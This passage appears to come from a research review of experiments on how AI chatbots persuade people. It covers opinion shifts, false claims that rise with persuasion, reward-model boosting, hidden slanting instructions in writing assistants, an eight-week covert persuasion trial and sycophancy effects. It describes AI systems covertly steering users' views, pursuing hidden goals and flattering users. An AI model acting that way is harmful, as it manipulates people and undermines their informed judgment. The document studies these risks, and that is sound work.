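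The claims became less accurate as their number increased. Across all conversations, 81% of claims were accurate. For the newer GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate when it was instructed to use facts, compared with 78% under other instructions. The newer version was also about 12.5 percentage points less accurate than the older one. When the researchers combined all the most persuasive settings, they estimated a persuasive effect of 15.9 points, with 30% of claims inaccurate.

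The false claims seem to be a by-product of packing in as many claims as possible, rather than the source of the persuasion. When the researchers told one large model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. This still raises a concern about harm, because a company that trained a chatbot only to be convincing could make it less truthful without intending to. The accuracy scores do not measure how many of the false claims participants came to believe.

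### Raising persuasion without a larger model

Some proposals for regulating AI apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computation. Such a threshold would miss much of the persuasiveness that Hackenburg and colleagues found. When the reward model selected its replies, Llama 3.1-8B, an open model small enough to run on a laptop, persuaded at least as well as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Training Llama itself took about a fiftieth of the computation used to train GPT-4o.

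The comparison somewhat overstates the small model's ability, because the reward model was itself a version of GPT-4o. Anyone copying the method would also need tens of thousands of conversations, each with a measurement of how it changed the user's opinion. Collecting this data would be hard for a small group, but less so for a company that can survey its own users.

The method also works on released models. A reward model of this kind only selects among the chatbot's replies, so it leaves the chatbot's weights unchanged, as does a new instruction. An operator can therefore make a released model more persuasive without any training that would count as producing a new model.

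This is a stronger objection to computation limits than to capability thresholds. A developer testing for peak capability could try the best instructions and add a reward model before measuring, just as OpenAI gives its models tools and scaffolds when it tests them for other risks. But a result can quickly go out of date. The two versions of GPT-4o had the same name but differed by more than a third in persuasive effect, so testing the first would have revealed little about the second.

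### Differences between models

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found that persuasion also depends on which company's model a person talks to, so instructions and post-training don't explain everything. The two experiments had 19,145 participants and covered two American issues, a $15 minimum wage and lower in-state college tuition for illegal immigrants. The researchers compared the share of people on the chatbot's side after the conversation with the share in a control group.

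In the second experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised that share by 18.7 percentage points, GPT-5 by 15.6, Gemini 3 by 14.7 and Grok 4 by 11.8. The companies ranked in nearly the same order in the first experiment, which used mostly older models, and the order was the same for both issues. Only the gap between Claude and Grok is large enough to be fairly sure of, since GPT-5 and Gemini were too close to separate. Still, the stable ranking suggests that a developer could find out before release whether its model is unusually persuasive by testing it on a few issues.

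The models reacted very differently to instructions, however. Chen and colleagues reused the instruction to provide facts that had worked best in the 2025 experiments:

| Model | Told only to persuade | Told to use facts and evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| Grok 4 | 10.4 | 13.7 |

GPT-5 was close to the worst result in the table when instructed to use facts and level with the best under the other instruction. The 9.4-point difference is larger than the 6.9 points between the average results for Claude and Grok. Each figure is uncertain by several points, but the older GPT-4.1 had also become less persuasive when instructed to use facts, falling from 17.1 to 12.7. A tester who tried only that instruction would have rated GPT-5 the least persuasive of the four models.

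These results also weaken the claim that AI persuades through facts. Chen and colleagues had a model rate 4,790 conversations for ten strategies. Using sources and numbers had no clear association with opinion change, and suggesting a concrete action, such as calling a state representative, had the strongest association. The ratings show only a correlation, and a chatbot may well suggest action to people who already seem to agree. But because these results disagree with the 2025 findings, the link between information density and AI persuasion probably doesn't hold in general.

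Chen and colleagues conclude that recent gains in general ability have made models substantially more persuasive. Their chatbots beat campaign advertisements. On immigration, the models gained an average of 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a video by a human advocate. An earlier study in a similar setting had found no significant difference. However, the differences between companies' models fit this explanation poorly. Grok 4 scored roughly twice as high as OpenAI's earlier o3 model on a difficult test of expert knowledge, but was the least persuasive of the four models in the second experiment.

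### The effect of speed and length

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared several leading models with skilled human persuaders. These included 56 competitive debaters, four of them world champions, who helped choose the issues, were paid to prepare and could win up to £1,000. Participants were not told whether their partner was human. The debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points, and the AI models moved them by 4.6 points more. Professional fundraisers, many of whom had held thousands of conversations, trailed the AI models by 5.9 points.

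The researchers then coached 43 of the debaters. Over two four-hour sessions, the debaters talked with the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions and saw what it would have written at any point in their own past conversations. They improved slightly, to 9.7 points, but still trailed the AI by 4.1.

The AI models normally wrote 294 words per message and replied in under a second, while debaters wrote about 54 words and took a minute and a half to reply. When instructions and delays brought the models close to the debaters' message length and speed, their lead over the coached debaters disappeared (0.0 points, with a margin of error of about 1.6 either way). The number of factual claims also fell, from about 37 per conversation to 12.

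The restriction reduced the AI's persuasive effect by 4.2 points, more than twice the effect that the 2025 experiments associated with a tenfold difference in training computation. Reply length and delay are ordinary product settings, and a company might change them to cut costs or because users prefer short answers. The experiment changed both together, so it doesn't show which mattered more. The model still plays an important role, since even the restricted AI matched some of the best debaters in the world.

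Beating a champion debater in a private chat falls somewhere between medium and high ("country-wide change agent") on the scale OpenAI used in 2023. How much this matters for a country depends on how many such chats take place.

How long the effect lasts also matters. In the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants from their debate and fundraiser experiments again after five to ten months. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, or about 14% of its original size, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

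### Other subjects, countries and outcomes

Most of this research concerns political opinions in Britain and the United States. A threshold for persuasion in general would need results that carry over to other subjects, but Google DeepMind's study suggests they often don't.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* reports nine experiments on public policy, finance and health with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants discussed a policy, divided an imaginary sum between a safe and a risky fund, or chose between two invented food supplements. Some talked with a Gemini model that had a hidden goal, such as steering them to the risky fund. One version of the model had explicit instructions to use manipulative techniques, while the other had only the goal and a ban on deceiving people. A control group read cards that argued for one side. Afterwards,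 participants could act on their choice, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of their bonus.

Compared with the cards, the model was most effective in finance, less so in public policy and least in health. The researchers concluded that results in one domain did not strongly predict results in the others. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026), Google DeepMind's summary of the work, gives this as a reason to test each high-stakes area separately. The conclusion is plausible, but it rests on only three domains, and the cards also differed between them. The health cards included supposed reviews from other users and were unusually convincing, which made the model look weaker by comparison. Results for participants in India also differed from those for participants in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons.

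Manipulative techniques were also a poor guide to success. In the policy experiments, 30.3% of the model's replies contained at least one when it was instructed to use them, compared with 8.8% when it was given only the goal, but the two versions were about equally effective. Appeals to fear or guilt were associated with less change in belief. A developer could therefore train its model to avoid obvious manipulation and pass a test for it without making the model any less persuasive.

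Changing people's opinions is also different from getting them to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), models asked British participants to sign real petitions with their name and email address. In the larger of two experiments, a conversation raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points. But the combinations of model and instruction that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. Telling the model to provide facts about the issue was among the most effective of eight instructions for changing opinions, but the least effective for getting signatures. With only 15 conditions in one experiment and eight in the other, the study could have missed a moderate link between changing opinions and getting signatures. Even so, a developer that tested only opinion change could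 misjudge which model is more dangerous.

Opinions changed mainly among people who had not already supported the petition, while signatures came mainly from people who had. A chatbot that only prompts users to act on views they already hold would barely change the results of an opinion survey, but it could affect turnout or donations. In the study of expert persuaders, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to charity. The AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and professional fundraisers raised it by 7 pence, but neither effect was detectable when participants made a new donation decision about four and a half months later.

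### Influence through a writing assistant

In all the experiments so far, the chatbot made a case to the participant. A writing assistant only suggests how to finish a sentence, so any influence comes through the design of the tool.

*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which 1,506 people wrote a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, while others saw suggested text in grey whenever they paused and could accept it word by word. The suggestions came from GPT-3, an early model by today's standards. The researchers added a hidden line to its input, telling it to explain why social media is good, or why it is bad. The model tended to follow writers who argued firmly for the opposite view, so the researchers inserted a second hidden line before the writer's latest sentence.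 The suggestions changed both what people wrote and what they said about social media in a later survey. The researchers call this "latent persuasion" and note that a model could have such a slant by accident.

Sterling Williams-Ceci, Mor Naaman and colleagues at Cornell University extended the work to subjects such as the death penalty and voting rights for felons, with more than 2,500 participants. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* (2026) reports that people who saw slanted suggestions moved almost half a point closer to the AI's position on a five-point scale, and that even those who accepted none of the suggestions shifted. Half a point is roughly an eighth of the scale, close to the effect of open argument in the chatbot experiments, though the methods differ too much for an exact comparison.

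*Reactive Writers* (2026), a study of how people work with such tools, offers a possible explanation. Writers stopped searching their own memory for ideas and instead judged and developed the ones the AI suggested. A person who rejects a suggestion has still spent time thinking about the AI's point instead of their own.

Most users did not notice the bias, and about three-quarters of those who had AI help called the suggestions reasonable and balanced. According to Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write* (2026), warning users about the bias before or after the writing task did not reduce the effect. Labels and disclaimers may therefore be a weak defence against this kind of influence.

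These experiments are strong evidence that influence doesn't require an argument, or even a conversation, but weaker evidence about the tools people use, because the researchers built in the slant. Jakesch and colleagues chose a strong slant to find out what was possible. Whether an ordinary writing assistant's suggestions lean one way on a given subject would first have to be measured, and a test that asked the model to be persuasive would not reveal this.

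### Experiments that fix exposure at 100%

In all these studies, the researchers decide who sees the persuasive content, a limitation that matters more for the argument about accumulated harm than for most other purposes. In the formula for net shift, this sets q, the share of users who are exposed, to 100%. The researchers also tell the model which side to take, so b is 1 within each group, and e is the effect of a model that is trying to persuade. All three values may differ for a product in ordinary use.

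If a political conversation moves opinions by 10 points, as in many of these experiments, but only one user in 200 has such a conversation, the average shift across all users is 0.05 points. A product redesign that raised the share to one in 20 would increase the average tenfold, to 0.5 points. No gain in persuasive ability found in these experiments comes close to tenfold. Naaman told Science News that 20,000 people in Pennsylvania are enough to flip an election. That may be true, but to estimate from the writing experiment whether a slanted assistant could sway that many, one has to know how many undecided voters use one to write about politics.

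Part of the problem is that participants were paid. In the 2025 experiments, they could stop after two exchanges without losing their fee but averaged seven, so many were probably interested. But they had already signed up for a paid study. Hackenburg and colleagues call people's willingness to hold long political discussions a critical bottleneck, and in the petition study they suggest that getting people to engage may matter more than choosing the right technique. A campaign would also have to pay to find voters and bring them into the conversation.

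The control groups also make it hard to estimate a chatbot's effect outside the laboratory. They mostly had a neutral conversation, watched an unrelated video or did nothing, whereas someone in everyday life who didn't ask a chatbot about a policy might have read a newspaper or talked to a neighbour. The chatbot's added effect is smaller than the experiments suggest if it replaces a source that would have moved the person's opinion in the same direction, and larger if that source would have moved it in the opposite direction.

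## Experiments lasting weeks on whether exposure adds up

People who use a chatbot in everyday life return to it day after day, so any influence has time to build up or fade. Single-conversation experiments leave out this repeated use and people's freedom to choose what they talk about. To include both, researchers have to keep people on the same chatbot for weeks. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) did this to study a political opinion in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. Other teams have run experiments lasting five days to four weeks on closeness, reliance and loneliness.

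### Eight weeks with a hidden instruction

Velez and his co-authors built their own chatbot platform, with web search, voice and other features of a commercial product, and invited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. Participants spent four weeks getting used to the platform, and the researchers paid them to do weekly tasks such as planning a trip. People who already used another chatbot could bring over a summary of their preferences. Average trust in the platform rose slightly over the four weeks, from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale.

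The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 active users into three groups for eight weeks, from early August to late September 2026:

- A stealth group of 1,422 people, whose chatbot had a hidden instruction to argue against their existing view of universal basic income (regular cash payments to everyone, without conditions).
- A control group of 1,106 people with an unmodified chatbot.
- A single-conversation group of 632 people, who used the unmodified chatbot for eight weeks and then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income as part of the final survey.

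Under the hidden instruction, a subtler version of Grok's unprompted political claims in May 2025, the chatbot could raise basic income at most once per conversation, in a sentence or two, and only when the conversation had already turned to topics such as jobs, money or taxes. If a participant had no view, the researchers picked a side at random. They chose basic income because they expected it to be an easy topic to persuade people about. Few Americans have firm views on it, and it fits into everyday talk about work. Economic problems came up in 1.8% of conversations on the platform, compared with 0.04% for abortion.

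| | Stealth, eight weeks | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Average shift towards the side the chatbot argued | 0.034 SD | 0.36 SD |
| Margin of error | ±0.035 SD | ±0.05 SD |
| Shift in support for a payment of $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |

One open conversation had about ten times the effect of eight weeks of covert argument. The covert argument's effect was only just distinguishable from zero, and the one-percentage-point result was not distinguishable from zero.

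### Intention-to-treat and the effect on people who met the argument

The figure of 0.034 SD is an intention-to-treat estimate, which compares people by assigned group, whether or not they received the treatment. This is the right number for measuring how a hidden instruction affects a whole user base, because it includes the users whom the argument never reached. The chatbot raised basic income in about 3.4% of the stealth group's conversations, and 40% of the group never had a conversation in which it came up. Sometimes the chatbot mentioned the policy without arguing its assigned side, and the average participant had only 1.2 conversations in eight weeks in which it did argue that side.

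To estimate the effect on the people who met the argument, one cannot simply compare them with the control group. People who talk to a chatbot about money and work may differ from other users in ways that also affect their opinions. The usual solution is to divide the intention-to-treat effect by the difference in exposure that the random assignment caused. Being in the stealth group raised the share of people who met the argument by 51 percentage points:

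effect on people who met the argument = 0.034 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.07 SD

Velez and colleagues report an effect of 0.068 SD. The division assumes that the hidden instruction had no effect on people with whom the chatbot never argued its side. If a passing mention influenced some of them, 0.068 is slightly too high.

In the formula for net shift, q (the share exposed) is 0.51 and e (the effect per exposed person) is 0.068. Lack of exposure explains only a factor of two in the tenfold gap between the stealth effect and the effect of the open conversation. Most of the gap comes from the weakness of each exposure, since even people who met the argument moved only about a fifth as far as people who had the open conversation. This is unsurprising because the exposures were brief. When the chatbot did raise basic income, the sentences naming it ran to a median of 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

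The models were capable of much more. Before the launch, the researchers tested the platform's two models on a separate sample in open conversations about basic income. DeepSeek V3.2, the default model, moved opinions by 0.56 SD, and Claude Sonnet 5, which participants could select for harder tasks, moved them by 0.82 SD. A test of peak capability would have correctly rated both models as strong persuaders, but it would have been a poor forecast of how much they moved opinions when they worked a sentence or two into conversations about something else.

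### Whether a larger dose moved people further

The gap between the stealth group and the others did not widen over seven weekly surveys, which asked a single question about basic income. It should have widened if influence builds up. The estimates ranged from −0.020 to 0.023 SD, and none was distinguishable from zero.

This is weaker evidence against build-up than it seems. After five weeks only a third of the stealth group had encountered the topic at all, so most of the people surveyed early on had not. Each weekly estimate also had a margin of error of nearly 0.04 SD, about as large as the final effect. A slow rise from zero to 0.034 SD would have looked much like the observed flat line. The surveys do make it unlikely that opinions were drifting towards a shift of 0.1 SD or more.

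Velez and colleagues also compared people who were likely to encounter the argument often with people who were not. To avoid relying on how participants behaved during the experiment, they replayed each person's conversations from the first four weeks under the hidden instruction and counted how often the chatbot would have brought up basic income. People in the top third on this measure later had 2.4 times as many persuasive conversations as people in the bottom third, but their views shifted no more.

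In absolute terms, however, the top third averaged 1.87 persuasive conversations and the bottom third 0.78, a difference of about one brief argument in eight weeks. An average of 1.2 conversations produced 0.034 SD, or roughly 0.03 SD each, so if doses add up perfectly, the top third should have moved about 0.03 SD further than the bottom third. The experiment was too small to detect a difference of that size, so its result is consistent both with repetition having no effect and with every repetition counting in full. It does show that a restrained chatbot gets few chances to repeat itself, even on a subject that its designers chose for that purpose.

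### How quickly the effects fade

A smaller test on the same platform gives better evidence on fading. During the third week, before the main experiment, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot. For half of them it argued that social media is good for mental health, and for the other half it gave a balanced account. The difference between the two groups then shrank:

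| Time of survey | Remaining effect |
|---|---|
| While the instruction was active | 0.17 SD |
| Three weeks later | 0.10 SD |
| Five to eight weeks later | 0.06 to 0.08 SD |
| About nine weeks later | 0.03 SD (not distinguishable from zero) |

Fading limits how far doses can add up. About 58% of the social media effect survived three weeks, or roughly 84% per week. By the earlier formula for fading effects, e ÷ (1 − r) with r at 0.84, the effect of weekly conversations would level off at about six times that of a single one, if each were as persuasive as the first. Monthly conversations would have a much lower ceiling, about 1.7 times the effect of a single one at the rate of fading in the British experiments of 2025.

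So the interval between exposures matters a great deal. Meeting an argument once a month has almost no cumulative effect. Daily exposure could in principle shift a person's views a lot, but nobody in these experiments met the same argument every day.

Another comparison also suggests that the effect fades. The stealth effect was 0.099 SD among people who had a suitable opening for the topic within 24 hours of the final survey, 0.059 among those who had one within seven days, and 0.034 in the whole sample. But these groups depended on how people chose to use the platform, so those with recent openings may have been heavier users. The chatbot also did not mention basic income in most conversations that had an opening. The researchers had planned a second survey four weeks after the first to measure fading directly, but cancelled it because the effect was already so small.

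### Changing the product changed the exposure

Velez and colleagues had expected nearly everyone in the stealth group to encounter the argument. When only a third had after five weeks, they changed the product. On September 9 they added an economics story to the daily news digest on each user's home screen, and a week later "conversation starters" that suggested economic and financial subjects. By the end of the experiment, the share who had encountered the topic had almost doubled, to 60%. At the earlier pace of about 32 new people a week, this would have taken another 11 weeks.

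The models and the hidden instruction stayed the same throughout, which directly supports the premise that a company can raise exposure through design, without a more capable model. However, all three groups received the new features at the same time, so the evidence is a before-and-after comparison in which no group went without them. The extra exposure produced no visible jump in the weekly estimates.

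Design can affect how much people use a chatbot as well as what they discuss. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab that randomly assigned people to a text version of ChatGPT or one of two voice versions. People given the more expressive voice used it for 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 minutes for text. *AI Persona, Service Consumption, and User Intent Entropy* (2026) describes an 18-day experiment on a live chatbot platform, where a "relational" persona increased the number of sessions by 3.4% in the first six days, 25.4% in the next six and 30.4% in the last six. Meanwhile, its effect on total time spent shrank from 9.3% to 2.6%. People came back more often for shorter visits, which gives a chatbot more chances to raise a topic but less time to develop it in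 each one.

A company that used its product this way would run some commercial risk. Participants in the stealth group were somewhat more likely to say that the platform was biased (by 0.12 SD) and that it was trying to persuade them (0.13 SD). They were also less willing to recommend it or keep using it (0.11 SD each). The differences were much larger for the open conversation, which people rated 1.55 SD higher on trying to persuade them. The stealth group trusted the platform as much as the control group did and sent about as many messages, but participants earned $4 for every week with at least ten conversations, which could have hidden a drop in use. The risk also depends on users noticing the persuasion, and most participants in the writing-assistant experiments did not.

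### Limits in both directions

Covert persuasion was probably easier in this experiment than it would be in ordinary life. Basic income is an obscure issue with supporters in both parties, and Velez and colleagues expect smaller effects on a polarised issue or in a prominent election. Payments also kept people talking, and the digest and conversation starters steered them towards the economy.

Other features of the study may have reduced the effect. The researchers deliberately wrote a mild instruction. They used only a system prompt, without the persuasion-focused post-training that had worked in the British experiments, and did not give the chatbot slanted sources. Participants had used the chatbot for only a month, and the consent form stated that they might see persuasive content.

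The experiment was also not designed to capture the influence of sycophantic chatbots, which agree with the user, because its chatbot always argued against the user's view. Users resist agreement less than argument, and agreement can shape the answer to almost any personal question. The evidence on sycophantic influence comes from studies of advice and attachment.

### Attachment, reliance and advice

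In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) varied how strongly a chatbot tried to form a relationship with its user. They used a steering vector, an adjustment to a model's internal activity that researchers can make stronger or weaker. At one extreme the model was warm, expressed emotions and claimed to have lived experiences, and at the other it was cold and formal. In the main experiment, 2,028 British adults signed up to talk with one of five versions for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, about either personal matters or government policy. Another 1,506 people had a single session and answered a follow-up survey about a month later.

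In the first conversation, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold versions on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth the difference was only 4 points. Attachment, however, increased. Sadness at the end of each week's conversations rose by about 2 points a week in all groups, and slightly faster with the warm versions, though most of the rise came in the final week, when people were about to lose access.

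After a month, people who had used a warm version were also about 6 points more likely to say they would seek AI companionship in future, and about 5 points more inclined to believe that AI is conscious. Kirk and colleagues found neither effect among people who had only one session. Repetition could explain the difference, but so could the timing of the questions. The repeated-exposure group answered right after their last conversation, while the single-session group answered a month after their only one, so a single conversation may have had an effect that faded before anyone measured it.

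One comparison avoids this problem. At the end of their last session, people in both experiments could leave at once or spend unpaid time saying goodbye to the chatbot. The odds of saying goodbye were twice as high after a month as after one session. But the researchers had not randomly assigned people to the two experiments.

The best evidence that reliance builds up comes from the four-week experiment, in which researchers assigned conversation topics at random. Reliance meant wanting to bring problems to the chatbot and acting on what it said. People who discussed personal matters relied on it more than people who discussed policy, and the gap widened from 7 points in the first week to 10 in the fourth.

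Appeal and attachment peaked at a moderate level of warmth and fell at the highest setting, perhaps because people found it off-putting. About 23% of participants grew sadder at parting from the chatbot while liking it less, a pattern that the researchers compare to the early stages of dependency. They estimate that for every 23 people given a warm version instead of a cold one, one more person showed this pattern. The classification uses only the direction of each person's trend, so it counts very slight changes along with large ones. The team also had the chatbot try to change people's moral judgements and charitable donations every week. Those results would bear directly on persuasion, but the team kept them for a separate paper.

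The shorter *Tailored to you* study (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) had 992 people talk to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. For some people the chatbot remembered earlier sessions, for others it had their answers to a long questionnaire, and for the rest it had no information about them. In all three groups, people felt closer to the chatbot with each session, told it more about themselves, thought it more competent and reported following more of its advice. Personalisation made little difference to most of these trends, in line with the weak effect of personal data on political persuasion. In the memory group and the group without personalisation, people also became less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances or experts for advice.

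Every group in that study used a chatbot, so some of the change may have had other causes, such as growing used to the daily questions. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, included a group without one. Over three weeks, 1,364 Americans either discussed personal problems every other day with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or had no chatbot. Compared with the neutral version, the sycophantic one narrowed the gap between people's inclination to ask the AI for advice and their inclination to ask friends and family by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale. The shift appeared early and persisted but did not grow. People with the sycophantic version were also slightly less satisfied with their real social interactions, although they spent as much time with others as before.

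The trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab is the one most often read as evidence that heavy use does harm. Its 981 participants used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day over 28 days. Those who spent more time with it ended up lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting levels. But participants chose how much time to spend beyond the minimum, so loneliness may have caused the heavier use. On average, participants became slightly less lonely over the month but also socialised less. Fang and colleagues point out that these changes could reflect the season, because the trial had no group without a chatbot.

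The results on repetition are therefore mixed:

| Outcome | Grew with repetition | Did not grow |
|---|---|---|
| Political opinion | | Velez and colleagues, eight weeks |
| Feeling close to the chatbot or understood by it | Akbulut and colleagues, five days; Ibrahim and colleagues, three weeks | Kirk and colleagues, four weeks (declined) |
| Acting on its advice, or intending to | Akbulut and colleagues, five days | Ibrahim and colleagues, three weeks |
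| Certainty about one's own view | | Ibrahim and colleagues, three weeks |
| Extra reliance from personal conversations | Kirk and colleagues, four weeks | |
| Sadness when conversations end | Kirk and colleagues, four weeks | |

The conflicting results on feeling understood are hard to explain. The studies used different models and topics, and their questions were not identical. The two results on advice could both be true if people warm to a chatbot's suggestions over the first few days and then stop changing. The finding on certainty is the closest to persuasion. If agreement from a chatbot steadily hardened people's opinions, certainty should have risen over three weeks of sycophantic conversations, but it stayed flat or fell slightly. These conversations were about personal problems, though, and the result might differ for politics.

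### Adding up within a person and across people

Nobody has yet shown that the effects of repeated exposure on political opinions add up within one person. The eight-week experiment included too few exposures to settle the question, and the effects fade so quickly that they would probably level off at a few times the effect of a single exposure unless people encountered the same message more than once a week. The evidence for build-up is stronger for reliance and attachment, but no experiment on either lasted longer than a month.

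Effects can add up across many people even if repeated exposure doesn't increase the effect on each person. The 0.034 SD effect is already an average over a whole group, most of whom encountered the argument once or not at all. Velez and colleagues warn that an effect of this size could still matter in a close election.

Persuasion adds up across people only if it moves them in a common direction. The headline figure can mislead here because it counts movement towards whichever side the chatbot argued, and the chatbot argued against basic income with 903 supporters and for it with 519 opponents. Estimated separately, opponents moved 0.057 SD towards the policy and supporters moved 0.022 SD away from it. Because there were nearly twice as many supporters, these shifts almost cancel, and the average opinion of the whole group would have moved by less than 0.01 SD. A company that wanted to change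 a vote would have to argue the same side with everyone. The experiment suggests how far that might move people who disagree, but not how it would affect those who already agree.

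## Usage records and cost models of how many people are reached

A persuasive message changes a person's mind only if they receive it and accept it. The political scientist John Zaller treated these as separate steps in 1992, and *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) applied the distinction to chatbots. In the formula for net shift, q stands for receiving the message and e for accepting it. Experiments with paid participants measure only e. To estimate how many people would receive a message in everyday life, researchers have tried recruiting people into political conversations, and companies have counted how often users start such conversations.

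### The price of a political conversation

Chen and colleagues asked whether chatbots or advertisements would change more votes per dollar for a campaign. They began with two survey experiments. In the first, about 5,200 Americans watched an unrelated video, watched a teacher argue for three minutes that illegal immigrants should qualify for in-state college tuition, or discussed the subject with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The teacher and the chatbot each raised support by about 13 percentage points, and about 5 points remained after five weeks.

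The second experiment, with 5,267 participants, compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with real 30- to 60-second campaign advertisements on immigration, transgender rights and the minimum wage. The chatbot again had no advantage. These results apply to models from around the start of 2025, but newer models beat campaign videos in a 2026 comparison by some of the same researchers.

Chen and colleagues then tried to get people to talk to a chatbot outside a survey. They bought advertisements on Meta's platforms inviting people to chat, first without payment and then with an offer of $1. They also worked out the cost of recruiting people through Prolific, a website where people take surveys for money. They divided the cost of a conversation by 0.05, the lasting effect of 5 percentage points, to get the cost per persuaded voter.

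| Method | Cost per conversation or view | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, unpaid volunteers from Meta advertisements | $3.68 | $74 |
| Chatbot, paid volunteers from Meta advertisements | $2.64 | $53 |
| Chatbot, paid participants from Prolific | $2.39 | $48 |
| YouTube advertisement that viewers can't skip | $0.05 | $100 |

Hedrih (2026) reports in *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* that the range for chatbots is $48 to $75 in the published version of the paper.

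Chatbots look cheaper here mainly because Chen and colleagues assumed that a chatbot would keep its full survey effect in the real world, while an advertisement would keep only 1%. People pay more attention to an advertisement in a survey than while waiting for a YouTube video to start, so the researchers asked 12 academics and campaign professionals how much of the survey effect would survive. The median answer was 14%, and the lowest was the 1% they used. With the median figure, an advertisement would cost about $7 per persuaded voter. If the chatbot also kept only 14% of its effect, it would cost about $340 to $530 per persuaded voter.

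Nobody knows the right discount for a chatbot. People who choose to start a conversation probably pay more attention than people waiting for an advertisement to end. But Chen and colleagues compared transcripts and found that people recruited through Meta were less willing to engage than paid participants on Prolific. The researchers acknowledge that they may have overstated the chatbot's effect, so their estimate is best read as a favourable case for chatbots.

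They concluded that chatbots did not yet pose a much greater threat than ordinary campaigning, because it was hard to get enough people to talk to one. Prolific had only about 110,000 active users in the United States, so reaching all of them would produce about 5,500 votes. On Meta, 8,253 people saw the advertisement offering payment, and 73 of them wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. At that rate, showing the advertisement to half of American adults would lead to 1.1 million conversations and 57,000 votes.

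That is more than the 21,000 votes they estimated for a month of YouTube advertisements reaching 42 million people. But the comparison again depends on the discount. If advertisements kept 14% of their survey effect, the same month would produce about 294,000 votes.

The cost model is for an outsider who has to find an audience. In the unpaid Meta campaign, each conversation cost $3.68, of which $3.63 went to advertising and five cents to running the AI model. A company whose chatbot people already use doesn't need the advertising. If it could have the same openly persuasive conversation with its own users, and the effect were the same, each persuaded voter would cost it about $1. Its main limit would be how often its users wanted to talk about politics.

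### How often users bring up politics

Many people could in principle have such conversations. About half of American adults use chatbots, and about 42% of those users search for information with them, according to a Pew Research Center survey cited in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026). That is roughly 130 million users, about 55 million of whom search for information.

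The most detailed public figures on what people discuss come from Anthropic. For *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026), the company classified 250,000 American conversations from one week on Claude.ai, its consumer service. EconoTimes' *Claude Will Add State-Based Voting Answers and Official Results* (2026) dates the sample to September 21–27. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) added figures for Election Day. *Mapping America’s Political Conversations with Claude* (2026), by the newsletter Free Systems, analyzed a separate set of Anthropic data from April and May, in which each conversation had one main topic.

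| What the classifier counted | Period | Share of US conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Politics as the main topic | April–May | About 0.5% |
| Any mention of politics, public policy or social issues | One week in September | 5.75% |
| Elections or voting | One week in September | 0.51% |
| Requests for advice on whom or what to vote for | One week in September | 0.01% |
| Any mention of politics, broadly defined | Election Day | About 10% |
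| Elections or voting | Election Day | More than 5% |

The first two rows differ more than tenfold, mostly because of how the classifiers defined politics. A question about a rent increase might touch on housing policy without having politics as its main topic. Either definition is valid, but estimating q requires deciding which conversations could plausibly change the belief in question. The 5.75% figure is probably much too high for a national election, while 0.5% may be too low for general attitudes to government or immigration.

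The share of political conversations also changes quickly. Conversations about elections or voting were about ten times as common on Election Day as in late September. Free Systems found a smaller rise around primaries. In eight states that held primaries in May, the share of political conversations grew from about 0.4% in April to 0.5% in May, while it hardly changed in 22 states with later primaries. A yearly average would therefore understate exposure just before a vote, when a shift in opinion has the least time to fade.

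Most users wanted information. In the Free Systems data, nearly half of political conversations produced an explanation and only 3% ended in advice or a recommendation. Requests for voting advice made up 0.01% of Anthropic's September sample, or about 25 conversations. The true number may be lower, because EconoTimes describes that percentage as the upper end of the 95% confidence interval. These low percentages are reassuring about the risk that chatbots tell people how to vote. But people who ask where the candidates stand may be undecided, and an incomplete or slanted answer could influence them as much as a recommendation would.

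Anthropic also found that people were much more likely to ask for help deciding how to vote in lower-profile contests, such as judicial races and ballot measures. Voters often know little about these contests, and a few thousand votes can settle some of them. A chatbot's influence might therefore matter most in contests where its effect is hard to see in national statistics.

### From conversations to people

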